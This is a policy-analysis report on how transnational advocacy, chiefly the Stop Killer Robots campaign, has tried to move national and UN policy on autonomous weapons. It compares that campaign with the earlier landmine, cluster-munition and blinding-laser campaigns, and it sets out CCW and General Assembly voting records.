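# Where transnational advocacy can and cannot move national AI policy

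## What transnational advocacy is and what counts as influence

Transnational advocacy is campaigning by groups in several countries that work together to change what governments do, usually on a matter that no government can settle alone. These groups, together with experts and sympathetic officials, form a transnational advocacy network. Such networks have pressed governments over landmines and torture, and since about 2012 some have turned to artificial intelligence. They want states to accept a norm, a shared standard of what states ought to do, whether or not it is written into law. How far they have succeeded depends a good deal on the government and on how success is defined.

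The AI campaigns fall into three fields. Campaigners on autonomous weapons want rules, mostly international, for systems that, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action. They lobby foreign and defence ministries. Campaigners on civilian AI and rights object to uses such as face recognition in public places, predictive policing and automated decisions about welfare or asylum, and they lobby parliaments and regulators for ordinary legislation. The youngest field concerns the safety of the most capable models. Its best-known demand came in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Other groups want compulsory testing before release, or a treaty. These campaigners have few governments to lobby, because only a few host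 the companies that build such models.

Some organisations work in more than one field. Privacy International, which litigates against government surveillance, also helps to run the main coalition on autonomous weapons, and the Future of Life Institute campaigns on both weapons and AI models. But the fields differ in how much one state can achieve by restraining itself alone. A parliament that bans police face recognition gets most of what it wanted whatever other countries do, while a defence ministry that gives up a weapon has to consider whether its enemy will do the same. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* acknowledges that voluntary American self-restraint "may not be sustainable if other countries begin to deploy" such weapons.

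### The Stop Killer Robots coalition

Much of the advocacy on weapons is done through one coalition, Stop Killer Robots. Non-governmental organisations formed it in October 2012 and launched it publicly in 2013, according to its *About Us* page. Human Rights Watch coordinated it until 2021. Several of the groups that lead it, including Human Rights Watch and Mines Action Canada, had previously campaigned against landmines and cluster munitions, and they brought the methods of those campaigns with them.

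Stop Killer Robots' *Annual Report 2025* reports 301 member organisations in 76 countries, a tenth more than the year before. That count measures the coalition's breadth, but not its members' size or influence. Amnesty International, a member, has more than seven million people in its movement, while Article 36, another member and an influential source of legal drafting, is a small team of specialists. The coalition is not rich. It began operating as an independent Swiss association in August 2025 and took in about 1.2 million Swiss francs by the end of that year. Its donors include the city and canton of Geneva, so it receives some government money even though it is non-governmental.

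The coalition's central demand is a binding instrument, a treaty or protocol that creates legal duties for the states that join it. In November 2012 Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic called for a pre-emptive ban on developing, producing or using "fully autonomous weapons". The coalition now asks instead for a treaty to "prohibit and regulate". This is close to what diplomats call the two-tiered approach, in which some systems would be unlawful in all circumstances and all others would be subject to limits and requirements. *Towards Multilateral Policy on Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blanchard and Goussac, 2025) traces that approach through a decade of talks. The coalition wants the prohibited systems to include those that target people. Both tiers rest on its standard of meaningful human control, under which a person must understand, direct and answer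 for each use of force.

In 2025 the coalition widened its remit to include AI-enabled targeting, decision-support systems and, more broadly, the automation of harm by armed actors, while keeping the treaty as its primary objective. A treaty confined to autonomous weapons might not cover a program that proposes targets for an officer to approve, because such a program is not an autonomous weapon on the usual definition, however hastily the officer approves the targets. The coalition also now describes a "pipeline of harm" that starts when someone collects personal data without consent and ends when an algorithm selects a person to attack. This links the weapons campaign to the civilian one, though the coalition does not claim expertise at every stage.

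Much of the daily work is routine organizing. In 2025 the coalition brought campaigners from ten countries to the Geneva talks, got 41 parliamentarians in eight countries to sign a pledge, and launched a statement for investors. It also held an event at the United Nations with Austria, which has led the General Assembly resolutions on the subject. The work with Austria shows how a network can find allies inside a government. It also shows why credit is hard to assign, since campaigners and Austrian diplomats who want a treaty have equal reason to use each other.

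### How the CCW decides, and how the General Assembly does

States have argued about autonomous weapons mainly within the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that now has 128 parties. The CCW, which Blanchard and Goussac describe as a framework, applies two general rules of the law of war, against indiscriminate attacks and against unnecessary suffering, through separate protocols on particular weapons. Its five protocols cover undetectable fragments, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and explosive remnants. According to the UN's disarmament office, UNODA, any party may propose another. A sixth protocol has been one obvious route to what the campaigners want. The parties held expert meetings from 2014 to 2016 and then set up a standing group of governmental experts. Since 2024 that group has worked on a "rolling text" of possible rules,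 but it has not settled whether the result would be binding.

The difficulty is the consensus rule, under which a decision passes only if no party objects. *Revisiting consensus in multilateral disarmament negotiations* (Ebo and Prizeman, 2026) distinguishes this from unanimity. A state can dislike much of a text, say so for the record, and still join the consensus as long as it does not formally object. Critics therefore say the rule gives each state a de facto veto, and supporters of a text often weaken it in advance to avoid an objection. In November 2026 the parties again failed to agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding ban (Ziegler, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, 2026).

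Deciding by consensus also distorts the evidence of how many states oppose a proposal. Ebo and Prizeman point out, in discussing nuclear talks, that states can "hide behind" the one delegation that objects. Counting objectors in Geneva therefore tends to undercount opponents.

The veto has a weaker legal basis than its effects suggest. The convention requires parties to adopt new protocols "in the same manner as this Convention", and because states adopted the convention by consensus, they have read that phrase as requiring consensus. Disarmament Insight (2011) noted that the word "consensus" appears in neither the relevant article nor the rules of procedure. *Majorities, Not Consensus*, a policy brief from the Hamburg peace research institute IFSH, goes further and cites a 1995 opinion of the UN's legal office that the conference may choose a different voting procedure. That may be right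 in law, but the states that benefit from the rule would resist losing it, and they have used it against campaigners as well as against texts. At the annual meeting in November 2024, Russia agreed to confirm the rules of procedure only with restrictions on observers, so the parties had to meet informally (Varella, *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society*, 2024).

In the UN General Assembly, by contrast, states can vote, so no single state can block a resolution. In its disarmament committee, 49 of the 63 drafts adopted at the 2025 session went to a vote. But resolutions are generally only recommendations, so the 164 governments that supported the December 2025 text on autonomous weapons took on no legal duty by doing so.

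The UN General Assembly can also adopt the text of a treaty. After Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on the Arms Trade Treaty in March 2013, its supporters took the draft to the Assembly, which adopted it within days by 154 votes to 3. Such a treaty still binds only the states that join it. Campaigners therefore have to choose between a forum where the military powers take part and can block a treaty, and one where a majority can adopt a treaty that the military powers may not join.

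### Four levels of influence

Influence here means a change that would not have happened without the campaign. The change can occur at four levels: the agenda, a government's stated position, legal text, and conduct. Blanchard and Goussac similarly distinguish the outputs of diplomacy, such as treaties and declarations, from its outcomes, such as a state not using a type of weapon.

Campaigners have the best claim to influence over the agenda. In Blanchard and Goussac's history, UN special rapporteurs and civil society groups raised autonomous weapons publicly between 2010 and 2013, before states held any formal talks. The CCW parties took up the issue at the end of 2013, at the suggestion of Brazil and France. Even here campaigners share the credit, because the immediate prompt was a report by Christof Heyns, the UN's independent expert on unlawful killings.

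Stated positions are easy to observe but also easy to overrate. Belgium's parliament endorsed a ban on the use of lethal autonomous weapons in July 2018, but the foreign ministry did not go as far. Human Rights Watch's *Stopping Killer Robots* (2020), a survey of 97 countries, found that Belgian officials had still not explicitly proposed new international law.

The clearest precedent for influence on legal text predates the AI campaigns. In 1995, the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons banned blinding laser weapons before any army had used them widely, and Human Rights Watch says it helped bring about the ban. The convention has no such protocol on autonomous weapons.

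Conduct matters most to the people whom weapons could harm, and it is the hardest level to observe. Conduct changes when, for example, a ministry cancels a programme or keeps a human decision in a system that could work without one. Seven years into the campaign, Human Rights Watch still listed China, Israel, Russia, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States as investing heavily in autonomous weapons. China had called for a ban in 2018, but then explained that the ban would cover use and not development or production. A researcher who looked only at stated positions would have counted China's call as a success.

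### The attribution problem

The hardest part is showing that something "would not have happened without the campaign," because nobody can observe what a government would have done otherwise. An American case from the coalition's first weeks shows how easily timing misleads.

On 19 November 2012, Human Rights Watch and the Harvard clinic published *Losing Humanity*, which called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons. Two days later, the US Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09, the first policy any country had announced on such weapons. Some observers immediately connected the two. Charli Carpenter, a political scientist who studies advocacy, wrote in *Parsing the DoD's Directive on Autonomous Weapons* (2012), a post on Duck of Minerva, that the Pentagon's approach "seems calculated to preempt" the report's main argument, but later in the post she doubted that this was its purpose.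 Gubrud, writing from the campaigners' side in *DoD Directive on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), said the Pentagon had "quietly released" the document as news of the report spread.

The publication of *Losing Humanity* cannot explain why the directive existed, because the directive came out two days later, which is not long enough to produce one. *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (Scharre 2023) records in its introduction that a departmental working group led by Paul Scharre drafted it. The text assigned approval powers to particular under secretaries and set testing requirements, and the deputy secretary signed it. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the Pentagon's Defense Science Board had already urged the department that summer to use autonomy "more aggressively".

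Advocacy might have had a smaller effect if officials who knew a critical report was coming hurried the release or adjusted a sentence. Officials could also have had critics in mind from the start, since a UN rapporteur had warned about lethal robots in 2010. The dates alone cannot show which of these happened, so researchers need process tracing, which means reconstructing the decision step by step from drafts, memoranda and interviews.

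Another method, preference attainment, ignores timing and measures how closely the final text matches what a group had asked for. It is hard to apply to the same US Department of Defense directive, because members of one campaign disagreed about how close the policy came to a ban. The directive allowed autonomous systems to use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as electronic attack, against equipment. Human-supervised systems could defend bases and crewed vehicles against sudden attacks, but could not select people as targets. Other systems needed approval from two under secretaries and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, before development and again before fielding. Human Rights Watch judged this "in effect a moratorium", with waivers, and a positive step. Gubrud, whose organisation belonged to the same campaign, saw at first glance "a stony rejection" of a ban. On the legal blog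 The Volokh Conspiracy, the law professor Kenneth Anderson welcomed the directive because it relied on repeated review and did not impose an absolute ban.

The campaigners' score depends on the baseline, since they got far less than a ban but more than no policy at all. Even a perfect match between their demands and the policy wouldn't show that they caused it, because armies have their own reasons for not wanting weapons that fire at the wrong target. The score also rises when a group asks for less, as the coalition did when it moved from "ban" to "prohibit and regulate."

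### Which states to compare

Campaigners face different obstacles in different states, so a comparison has to group states by the obstacles that matter. One is limited civic space. Civic space is the legal and practical freedom of groups to organise, raise money, publish and criticise the government. Another obstacle is military threat, and this report uses the term "security-exposed technology leader" for a state that builds advanced military or AI systems and plans for war with a named adversary.

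Sorting countries by whether they are democracies and how much military threat they face gives three working groups. The first is democracies under less threat, including Austria, Belgium and New Zealand. The second is democracies that lead in technology and face armed rivals: the United States, Israel and South Korea. The third is non-democracies, chiefly China and Russia. These two are also technology leaders with armed rivals, so when they ignore campaigners, it is hard to tell whether the cause is the lack of civic space, the rivalry, or both.

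Exposure to threat is a matter of degree, so where to draw the line is a judgement. Finland has a long border with Russia. Britain and France have nuclear weapons and large arms industries, but no hostile army at the frontier. A state's position on a treaty does not settle which group it belongs in. France, Finland and Pakistan were all among the 42 states that declared themselves ready in September 2025 to move towards negotiations, and Pakistan, which has fought several wars with India, had called for a ban years earlier. It would be circular to put such states in the "less threatened" group because they favour a treaty, and then to find that less threatened states favour treaties. The sorting has to rest on adversaries, military planning and technical capacity, and borderline cases such as Britain should be tried in both groups to see whether a conclusion still holds.

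## Theory and earlier weapons campaigns

Sorting states by regime and military threat is useful only if there is reason to expect campaigners to fare differently in each group. Political scientists have proposed several reasons why they might, most of them in the 1990s and mostly from studies of human rights, women's suffrage and landmines, but they disagree about which governments campaigners can move. The treaties against landmines and cluster munitions are now old enough, and their members have experienced enough wars, to provide a test of these explanations.

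### Theories of how campaigns move governments

The best-known theory is the boomerang, which Margaret Keck and Kathryn Sikkink described in 1998. A group whose own government ignores it sends its evidence to allies abroad, who lobby their own governments or an international organisation to put pressure on the first government. The pressure may be material, such as a threat to cut aid or trade, or it may be shaming, which is public criticism of a government's policy meant to damage its reputation. Keck and Sikkink thought the method worked best against legal inequality and against bodily harm to vulnerable people, especially where the chain from cause to injury is short.

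The boomerang should matter most where a government shuts domestic groups out but still needs something from abroad, and least in a democracy such as Austria or Belgium, where campaigners can go straight to a minister. China and Russia shut groups out, but they need little that other governments would withhold over a weapon. The boomerang also depends on a domestic group to send evidence abroad. Hall, Reiners and colleagues (2025) report in *Challenges and Opportunities for Transnational Advocacy* that 130 countries have restricted non-governmental organisations' access to foreign funding, and that many governments use digital surveillance against activists. They add that private law firms that take on human rights work for free escape these restrictions, which leaves the route partly open.

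Whatever the regime, autonomous weapons may also leave no injured group at home to start the sequence, because the people an American or Israeli weapon would harm mostly live in other countries.

Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink's norm life cycle, also from 1998, describes how a norm spreads among states. In the first stage, committed advocates persuade a few governments to adopt it. If enough governments do so, the norm passes a tipping point and "cascades", meaning that others adopt it quickly, often without any pressure at home, because they want to look legitimate and to belong. In the last stage, people take the norm for granted and stop arguing about it. Women's suffrage is their main example. The first twenty states took from 1848 to 1930 to give women the vote, and some 48 more did so in the next twenty years.

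Finnemore and Sikkink put a norm's tipping point at roughly a third of all states. Support for a landmine ban reached that level in May 1997, with about 60 governments, and more than 120 signed the treaty that December. They also considered some states critical, meaning that the norm cannot achieve its purpose without them. Britain and France were critical on landmines because they produced mines, and both began supporting the ban in mid-1997.

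On this theory, democracies under less threat should move first and the rest should follow once the norm tips. The theory is hard to apply to autonomous weapons because the critical states are the ones building them. It is also unclear which measure of support to use. In September 2025, 42 states, almost exactly a third of the parties to the CCW, were ready to move towards negotiations. That December, 164 states, more than four-fifths of the UN's members, supported the General Assembly's resolution. Finnemore and Sikkink conceded that nobody had yet explained why norms tip, or how to tell in advance when one will.

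Thomas Risse, Stephen Ropp and Kathryn Sikkink built their spiral model in 1999 to explain how repressive governments come to respect human rights. A government first represses its critics, then denies that outsiders have any right to complain. Under continued pressure it makes tactical concessions, such as releasing a few prisoners. It intends to give up little, but the concessions give domestic groups some room to act and a promise they can quote. Later the government accepts the norm in law, and in the final phase it follows it. China's 2018 call for a ban on using autonomous weapons, but not on developing them, looks somewhat like a tactical concession. To reach the model's next phase, China would need domestic groups that are free to hold the government to that position.

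*The Persistent Power of Human Rights*, a later book by Risse, Ropp and Sikkink, examines when governments move from commitment to compliance. The cases now included great powers, covering China's continuing resistance to human rights pressure and the Bush administration's treatment of the norm against torture. The American case matters here because the United States moved away from compliance, breaking a norm it had accepted in law when its officials believed that security required it. So the model allows for failure in democracies facing a threat as well as in non-democracies.

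These theories all start from a campaign that already exists. Charli Carpenter's work on gatekeepers examines how groups choose what to campaign about in the first place. She argues that a few well-connected organisations largely decide which causes get attention, because smaller groups wait for them to act and then follow. In disarmament the gatekeepers are Human Rights Watch and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body that promotes the laws of war. In World Politics Review's *The Politics of Advocacy*, Carpenter dates the first calls for a ban on killer robots to 2004 and says advocacy groups virtually ignored these calls until Human Rights Watch published its report in 2012. Within a month nine well-known organisations had joined the steering committee of a new campaign, and by mid-May 2013 the campaign had 29 members.

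That timing fits gatekeeping well, but Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen (2019) argue in *‘Targeting Lethal Weapons’* that the theory overstates the big organisations' role. They traced six disarmament campaigns through website links, interviews and the careers of individual staff, and found that the same small group of professionals moved between organisations and led one campaign after another. On their account, a campaign starts when these people have time and money to spare, and when organisations compete to be first on a new issue.

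Killer robots were otherwise an odd choice for a campaign. They had no victims yet and were hard to explain in a sentence, and no government had offered to sponsor a ban. Some humanitarians thought robots might spare civilians. The same circle of groups was already campaigning on nuclear weapons and on the use of explosives in populated areas. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen describe "campaign pathologies", in which competition leads groups to start campaigns without the money or political support to win them.

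Neither version of the theory predicts much about how a given government will respond, but both imply that an issue's place on the UN's agenda is weak evidence that states will act on it. If autonomous weapons reached the agenda because experienced campaigners were free to work on them, there is no reason to think the military powers were any more willing to give them up.

Realists, who explain what states do by power and security, reply to all of these theories that states give up only the weapons they do not need. They would expect a government to accept a ban when the weapon is obsolete or easy to replace, or when an ally would do most of the fighting. They would also expect the United States, Israel and South Korea to behave much like China and Russia, and campaigners to succeed mainly where little is at stake. This argument can easily become circular, because a state's decision to sign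 a ban can be taken as proof that it did not need the weapon. As with sorting states into groups, testing the claim requires independent evidence, such as war plans, stockpiles or recent use.

### Blinding lasers, landmines and autonomous weapons compared

In 2020 Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer, two political scientists in Germany, asked whether the methods of earlier weapons campaigns suited autonomous weapons. They compared the campaign against autonomous weapons with those that led to bans on blinding lasers in 1995 and anti-personnel landmines in 1997. Sauer is a sympathetic critic, since he belongs to the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, the group of scholars that first pressed for a ban on autonomous weapons.

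Rosert and Sauer divided campaign strategy into three parts. The first is how campaigners describe the issue and which existing rules they attach it to. The second is how they deal with other actors, including whom they recruit, lobby and shame. The third is the institution they work through, which they can choose, try to reform or leave for another.

The harm from blinding lasers was easy to imagine, doctors could not repair it, and the law of war already prohibited weapons that cause unnecessary suffering. Sweden and Switzerland raised the issue in 1986. The ICRC took it up three years later and held four meetings of experts on the technical, medical, psychological and legal questions, without openly shaming any government. The United States at first opposed a ban, but later led support for one and adopted its own policy against using such lasers.

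American diplomats also got their way on the scope of the ban. France and Germany wanted to outlaw blinding as a method of warfare, but the protocol that states adopted in October 1995 covers only weapons designed to cause permanent blindness. Armies could still use lasers to find ranges, guide munitions and damage sensors, even though these might accidentally injure someone's eyes.

Landmines were harder to ban because armies regarded them as lawful, defensive and indispensable. Campaigners countered with field hospital data on how widespread the injuries were, photographs of the victims, and studies that cast doubt on how far mines had affected the outcome of wars. Rosert and Sauer write that the campaign presented civilians as the most likely victims "despite data to the contrary". The International Campaign to Ban Landmines, which began in 1992, grew to more than a thousand organisations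 and published lists of the governments that objected to a ban.

When the CCW's review conference agreed only on limits for mines, Canada invited willing governments to negotiate elsewhere, in what became the Ottawa Process. They could decide by a two-thirds majority, and only states that supported a ban had full voting rights. China, India and Russia stayed away. The United States took part and tried to weaken the text. Governments signed the treaty in December 1997, after 14 months.

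Autonomous weapons lack much of what helped in those cases. They leave no characteristic injury comparable to blindness or a lost leg, and from the outside they may look just like remotely operated weapons. Engineers can add autonomy to almost any system, and its degree can vary from one task to the next, so it is hard to say which weapons a ban would cover. The law is also less helpful, because an autonomous weapon does not necessarily break the rule that soldiers must distinguish civilians from combatants. It would break the standard of meaningful human control, but that standard is not yet binding.

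The campaign also had fewer useful allies among governments. When Rosert and Sauer wrote, only 30 parties to the CCW supported a ban. Most were from the global South, and Austria was the only European Union member. Rosert and Sauer saw no "champion state" comparable to Canada on landmines or Norway on cluster munitions. Raising awareness, supplying expertise and building coalitions had carried over well from the earlier campaigns.

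They made three recommendations. Campaigners should argue less that machines cannot tell civilians from soldiers, and more that letting a machine decide to kill violates human dignity. Better sensors might answer the argument about civilians but not the one about dignity. A treaty should impose a duty to keep weapons under human control instead of banning a category that nobody can define. Supporters should stay in the CCW, challenge its consensus rule and press for a majority vote.

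The coalition has adopted much of the recommended design, though Rosert and Sauer acknowledge that it had begun to do so before they published. The consensus rule remains in place, and supporters have turned to the General Assembly, where Austria has partly acted as a champion state. Austria can sponsor resolutions, but it is not a military power whose example would worry other military powers.

Rosert and Sauer studied two successful campaigns and one unfinished one, but none that had clearly failed. They say that their comparison cannot rank the elements of strategy or show which combination would be enough. They think it confirms that the elements are necessary, but two cases are weak evidence for that. A realist would also say that the study leaves out the main difference between the campaigns, which is that autonomy promises a leading army far more than blinding lasers or landmines ever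 did. If so, better strategy might win over more governments but not the military powers that matter most.

### Did the campaign raise the alarm too far?

Solovyeva and Hynek (2023) make a harsher criticism in *When stigmatization does not work*. They argue that the campaign against killer robots failed to get a ban partly because it frightened people. They start from the concept of securitisation, which means presenting an issue as an existential threat that calls for emergency measures. In their view, advocates over-securitised killer robots by making the danger look more urgent and important than an expert debate would have.

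They argue that one cause was that too many people were speaking. Human Rights Watch's definition covered weapons that select and engage any target, while Amnesty International's covered only those that select and engage humans. The Dutch peace group PAX wrote that killer robots did not yet exist, but another website campaigning for a ban said they were "already here". Some supporters spoke as if artificial intelligence defined the problem, though the ICRC pointed out that an autonomous weapon does not have to use it.

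The other cause was that advocates and the press tied the issue to other fears, such as those about murderous robots in films, machines turning on their makers, and racial and gender bias in software. Opponents made use of all this. Russia complained in 2017 that there were no working samples of the weapons to discuss, and China said in 2018 that the weapons had no clear, agreed definition. In 2020 Christopher Ford, an American assistant secretary of state, mocked the activists for relying on "Skynet", the computer in the *Terminator* films.

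Campaigners have distanced themselves from the film imagery. In 2013, one of the coalition's first statements quoted the roboticist Noel Sharkey as saying that killer robots were not "self-willed" machines like those in *Terminator*. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who supports the campaign, said he had tried to persuade journalists to stop using the image and had "failed miserably". Solovyeva and Hynek report both remarks and accept that the press spread much of the imagery, but the coalition itself chose the term "killer robots".

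There is little evidence that any of this prevented a treaty. Opponents complained about definitions and made fun of the imagery, but they might also have rejected a ban on better-defined weapons, since a government that wants a weapon will raise whichever objection is easiest. The landmine campaign also had a huge membership, appealed to emotion and used data selectively, and it got its treaty. Solovyeva and Hynek would answer that a mine is a simple object and an autonomous weapon is not. That seems right, but then complexity, rather than alarm, explains most of the difference in outcome.

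They end by asking whether a more expert debate, aimed at the minimum everyone could accept, might do better. The governmental experts' talks in Geneva have partly tested that idea, and they have not yet led to negotiations on a ban.

### Who stayed out of the landmine and cluster munition treaties

Cluster munitions scatter small bomblets over a wide area, and those that fail to explode act like landmines. After talks on them stalled in the CCW, Norway invited governments to negotiate outside it, much as Canada had done on mines. States signed the Convention on Cluster Munitions in December 2008. More than 110 states now belong to it, and more than 160 to the landmine treaty. China, India, Israel, Pakistan, Russia, South Korea and the United States have joined neither.

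Democracies make up more than half of that list, so regime type is a poor guide to which states stayed out. It is not much better as a guide to which states joined. Belarus, for example, is an authoritarian ally of Russia and joined the landmine treaty in 2003. Military threat is a better guide. South Korea faces North Korea across a mined frontier, India and Pakistan are old enemies, and American governments long gave the defence of South Korea as their reason for not signing the landmine treaty.

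Britain, France, Germany and Japan joined both treaties, so strength or advanced technology alone did not keep states out. All four had American protection and, at the time, no enemy likely to invade by land, so a realist would expect them to join. But these cases also fit Finnemore and Sikkink's account, because Britain and France made their decisions on landmines just before the rush of signatures.

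The boomerang model, in which groups blocked by their own government seek pressure from abroad, explains less about these campaigns. Much of the evidence on landmines came from poor, heavily mined countries, but many of the groups that used it were Western and had easy access to their own governments. The great powers' opposition may even have helped the landmine and cluster munition treaties, since it left Canada and Norway free to lead and get the credit.

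### Whether non-members changed their conduct

Disarmament campaigners often deliberately exclude the states most likely to object when they write new norms, and then count on stigma to restrain the states outside. Denise Garcia, a political scientist who has spent years among these groups, reported this in an article that Carpenter summarised on Duck of Minerva. One activist told Garcia, "They may not join the treaty, but the treaty will join them." Carpenter thought this an important insight but said that scholars still had to test how well the method worked.

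The landmine campaign offers a good deal of evidence that transnational advocacy can change how states behave. Rosert and Sauer, writing before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, credited the mine ban treaty with almost completely halting the use, production and trade of anti-personnel mines. The United States, although outside the treaty, laid hardly any in the three decades after the 1991 Gulf War. In 2014 it renounced their use except in defence of South Korea.

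It is less clear how much of this the treaty caused. Congress halted American exports of anti-personnel mines in 1992, five years before the treaty existed, so only the wider campaign might have contributed to that decision. The 2014 renunciation was also easy to undo. The first Trump administration cancelled it in 2020, and the Biden administration restored it in 2022. But in November 2024 the Biden administration agreed to send anti-personnel mines to Ukraine, where Russia had been laying them on a very large scale.

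Restraint on cluster munitions followed a similar course. After using them heavily in Iraq in 2003, the United States is known to have used them only once in the next twenty years, in a 2009 strike in Yemen. Textron, the last American manufacturer, announced in 2016 that it would stop making them. But Russia and Ukraine both used them after the 2022 invasion, and in July 2023 the United States began supplying them to Ukraine, which was running short of ordinary shells.

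So non-members did show restraint while they were fighting wars in which they could manage without the weapons, but they abandoned it when a friendly army had to stop an invasion. This is still more restraint than a strict realist would predict, since reputation made some difference. But it gives little reason to expect that a treaty on autonomous weapons would restrain the powers outside it in a major war.

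### The withdrawals from 2025

States then began to leave the treaties. Lithuania's withdrawal from the Convention on Cluster Munitions, the first by any state, took effect on 6 March 2025. Later that month the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended leaving the landmine treaty, and on 1 April Finland's government said it would prepare to leave as well. All five countries border Russia, though Lithuania and Poland border only its Kaliningrad territory. A withdrawal takes effect six months after a state gives notice to the UN.

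| State | Joined the landmine treaty | Gave notice | Withdrawal took effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estonia | May 2004 | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Latvia | July 2005 | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Lithuania | May 2003 | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Finland | January 2012 | 10 July 2025 | 10 January 2026 |
| Poland | December 2012 | 20 August 2025 | 20 February 2026 |

Ukraine is at war, and under the landmine treaty a withdrawal by a state at war does not take effect until the war ends. In July 2025, instead of withdrawing, Ukraine announced that it was suspending the treaty's operation, which the treaty does not provide for.

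These withdrawals fit poorly with the norm life cycle, which predicts that people will have stopped arguing about a norm by its last stage. The countries that withdrew were established European democracies that had been parties to the treaty for at least twelve years. Finland's parliament voted 157 to 18 to leave. The spiral model fits somewhat better, because its later version includes the case of a democracy that went back on a commitment under threat.

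Realists offer the simplest explanation, which is that threats drive policy. In each of the five countries, policy changed as the threat grew, while the regime stayed the same. This is stronger evidence than a comparison between countries such as Austria and China, which differ in many other ways.

But realism explains only part of this. Finland bordered Russia when it joined the treaty in 2012, and it then destroyed about a million mines that its army had relied on for defence. So a state with a powerful neighbour gave up a weapon it thought useful, if only for a time. Norway, which also borders Russia, chose to stay in the treaty when the others left. Its border is much shorter than Finland's, which fits the realist explanation, but Norway had also hosted the final negotiations in 1997 and its reputation was tied to the treaty.

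The Finnish case also shows that a state's diplomatic position may be a poor predictor of what it will later give up. Finland gave notice that it would withdraw from the landmine treaty about two months before it joined the 42 states ready to move towards negotiations on autonomous weapons. The two positions are compatible, because supporting negotiations requires no military sacrifice from a government until there is a treaty to join.

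### When a government accepts a norm: an illustration

A simple inequality shows how political pressure and military need might combine. Suppose that a government accepts a norm when

P + vq > M

where P is the political cost of refusing, v is the value to the government of its rivals' restraint, q is the chance that the rivals comply, and M is the military advantage it gives up. The numbers that follow are invented to show how the parts work together. They are not data about any country.

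A government for which P = 3, v = 4, q = 0.5 and M = 2 accepts, because the left side is 3 + (4 × 0.5) = 5, which is more than 2. It would accept even if it were sure that its rivals would cheat, because the political damage from refusing is already greater than the advantage it gives up. Campaigners can win over a government like this by themselves.

A government under serious threat might have P = 3, v = 10, q = 0.1 and M = 8. It faces the same political pressure and would gain much more from its rivals' restraint, but it does not expect them to comply. The left side is 3 + (10 × 0.1) = 4, which is less than 8, so the government refuses. If campaigners relied on pressure alone, they would have to raise P from 3 to more than 7. If verification raised q to 0.6 instead, the left side would be 3 + 6 = 9 and the government would accept. With P still at 3, it would accept once q exceeded 0.5.

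The theories differ over which of these quantities campaigners can change. Keck and Sikkink's boomerang model and the norm life cycle both focus on P. In the norm life cycle, refusing becomes harder as more states join. Realists regard P as small and focus on M and q. The landmine campaigners tried to change M as well as P by publishing studies that questioned whether mines were much use. For blinding lasers, M was low from the start because the protocol let armies keep nearly all their other uses of lasers.

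Finland's decisions to join the landmine treaty and later leave it also fit the inequality. Russia never joined, so q was close to zero throughout. Finland must therefore have joined because P was greater than M. By 2025 the war in Ukraine had raised M, and leaving together with four other countries probably lowered P. This is an interpretation after the event, and nobody has measured P or M.

Among other simplifications, the inequality treats a government as a single actor, when its foreign and defence ministries may assign very different values to P and M. Strictly, v and q should cover only the restraint by rivals that results from the government's own acceptance. If rivals would hold back or cheat regardless, accepting gains the government no extra restraint from them.

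Raising q is also harder for autonomous weapons than it was for landmines. An inspector can count mines in a depot and watch soldiers destroy them. Autonomy depends largely on software, so an army could show inspectors a remotely controlled drone and change its program after they left. To verify a limit on autonomy, inspectors would probably need access to the code or to records of how units used the weapon in combat, and armies have strong reasons to keep both secret.

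## Voting records on autonomous weapons

Votes in the UN General Assembly allow a first comparison between groups of states, because almost every government takes part and the UN records how each one voted. Austria has brought a resolution on lethal autonomous weapons to the Assembly every year since 2023. Members vote on it twice. The First Committee, which handles disarmament and includes every member state, votes around the start of November, and the full Assembly, or plenary, normally votes on the same text in December. Some delegations miss one of the two votes, so committee totals can show a trend only when compared with earlier committee totals.

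| Year | First Committee (for, against, abstaining) | Plenary (for, against, abstaining) |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164, 5, 8 | 152, 4, 11 |
| 2024 | 161, 3, 13 | 166, 3, 15 |
| 2025 | 156, 5, 8 | 164, 6, 7 |

In October 2026 the committee approved a fourth resolution with 163 votes in favour, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. That was seven more than in the committee's 2025 vote and one fewer than in 2023.

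Yes votes in the UN General Assembly plenary rose from 152 for *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2023) to 166 for its successor, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024), but better attendance accounts for the whole increase. Twenty-six states did not take part in the 2023 vote, which fell on the Friday before Christmas, and the roll calls show that 17 of them voted yes a year later. Among the states that voted both times, support fell by three votes. Four moved to yes (Madagascar, Mali, Niger and the United Arab Emirates), and seven moved from yes to abstention (Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Nicaragua, Poland, Romania and Ukraine).

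### What the resolutions asked for

None of the first three resolutions asked states to start negotiating a treaty. The 2023 resolution affirmed that international law applies to autonomous weapons and requested a report from the UN Secretary-General on governments' views. CADE's *UN General Assembly adopts resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* reports that the resolution also expressed concern about the weapons' effect on global and regional stability. A government that intends to build these weapons could still agree to all of this.

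The 2024 text went a little further by convening two days of consultations in New York. These were open to all UN members, including states outside the CCW, and to the Red Cross, companies and campaigners. Stop Killer Robots complained in *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024) that a few "highly-militarised states" had forced the sponsors to reduce the resolution's scope. Even so, the resolution moved part of the discussion out of the CCW, and 96 states attended the consultations in May 2025.

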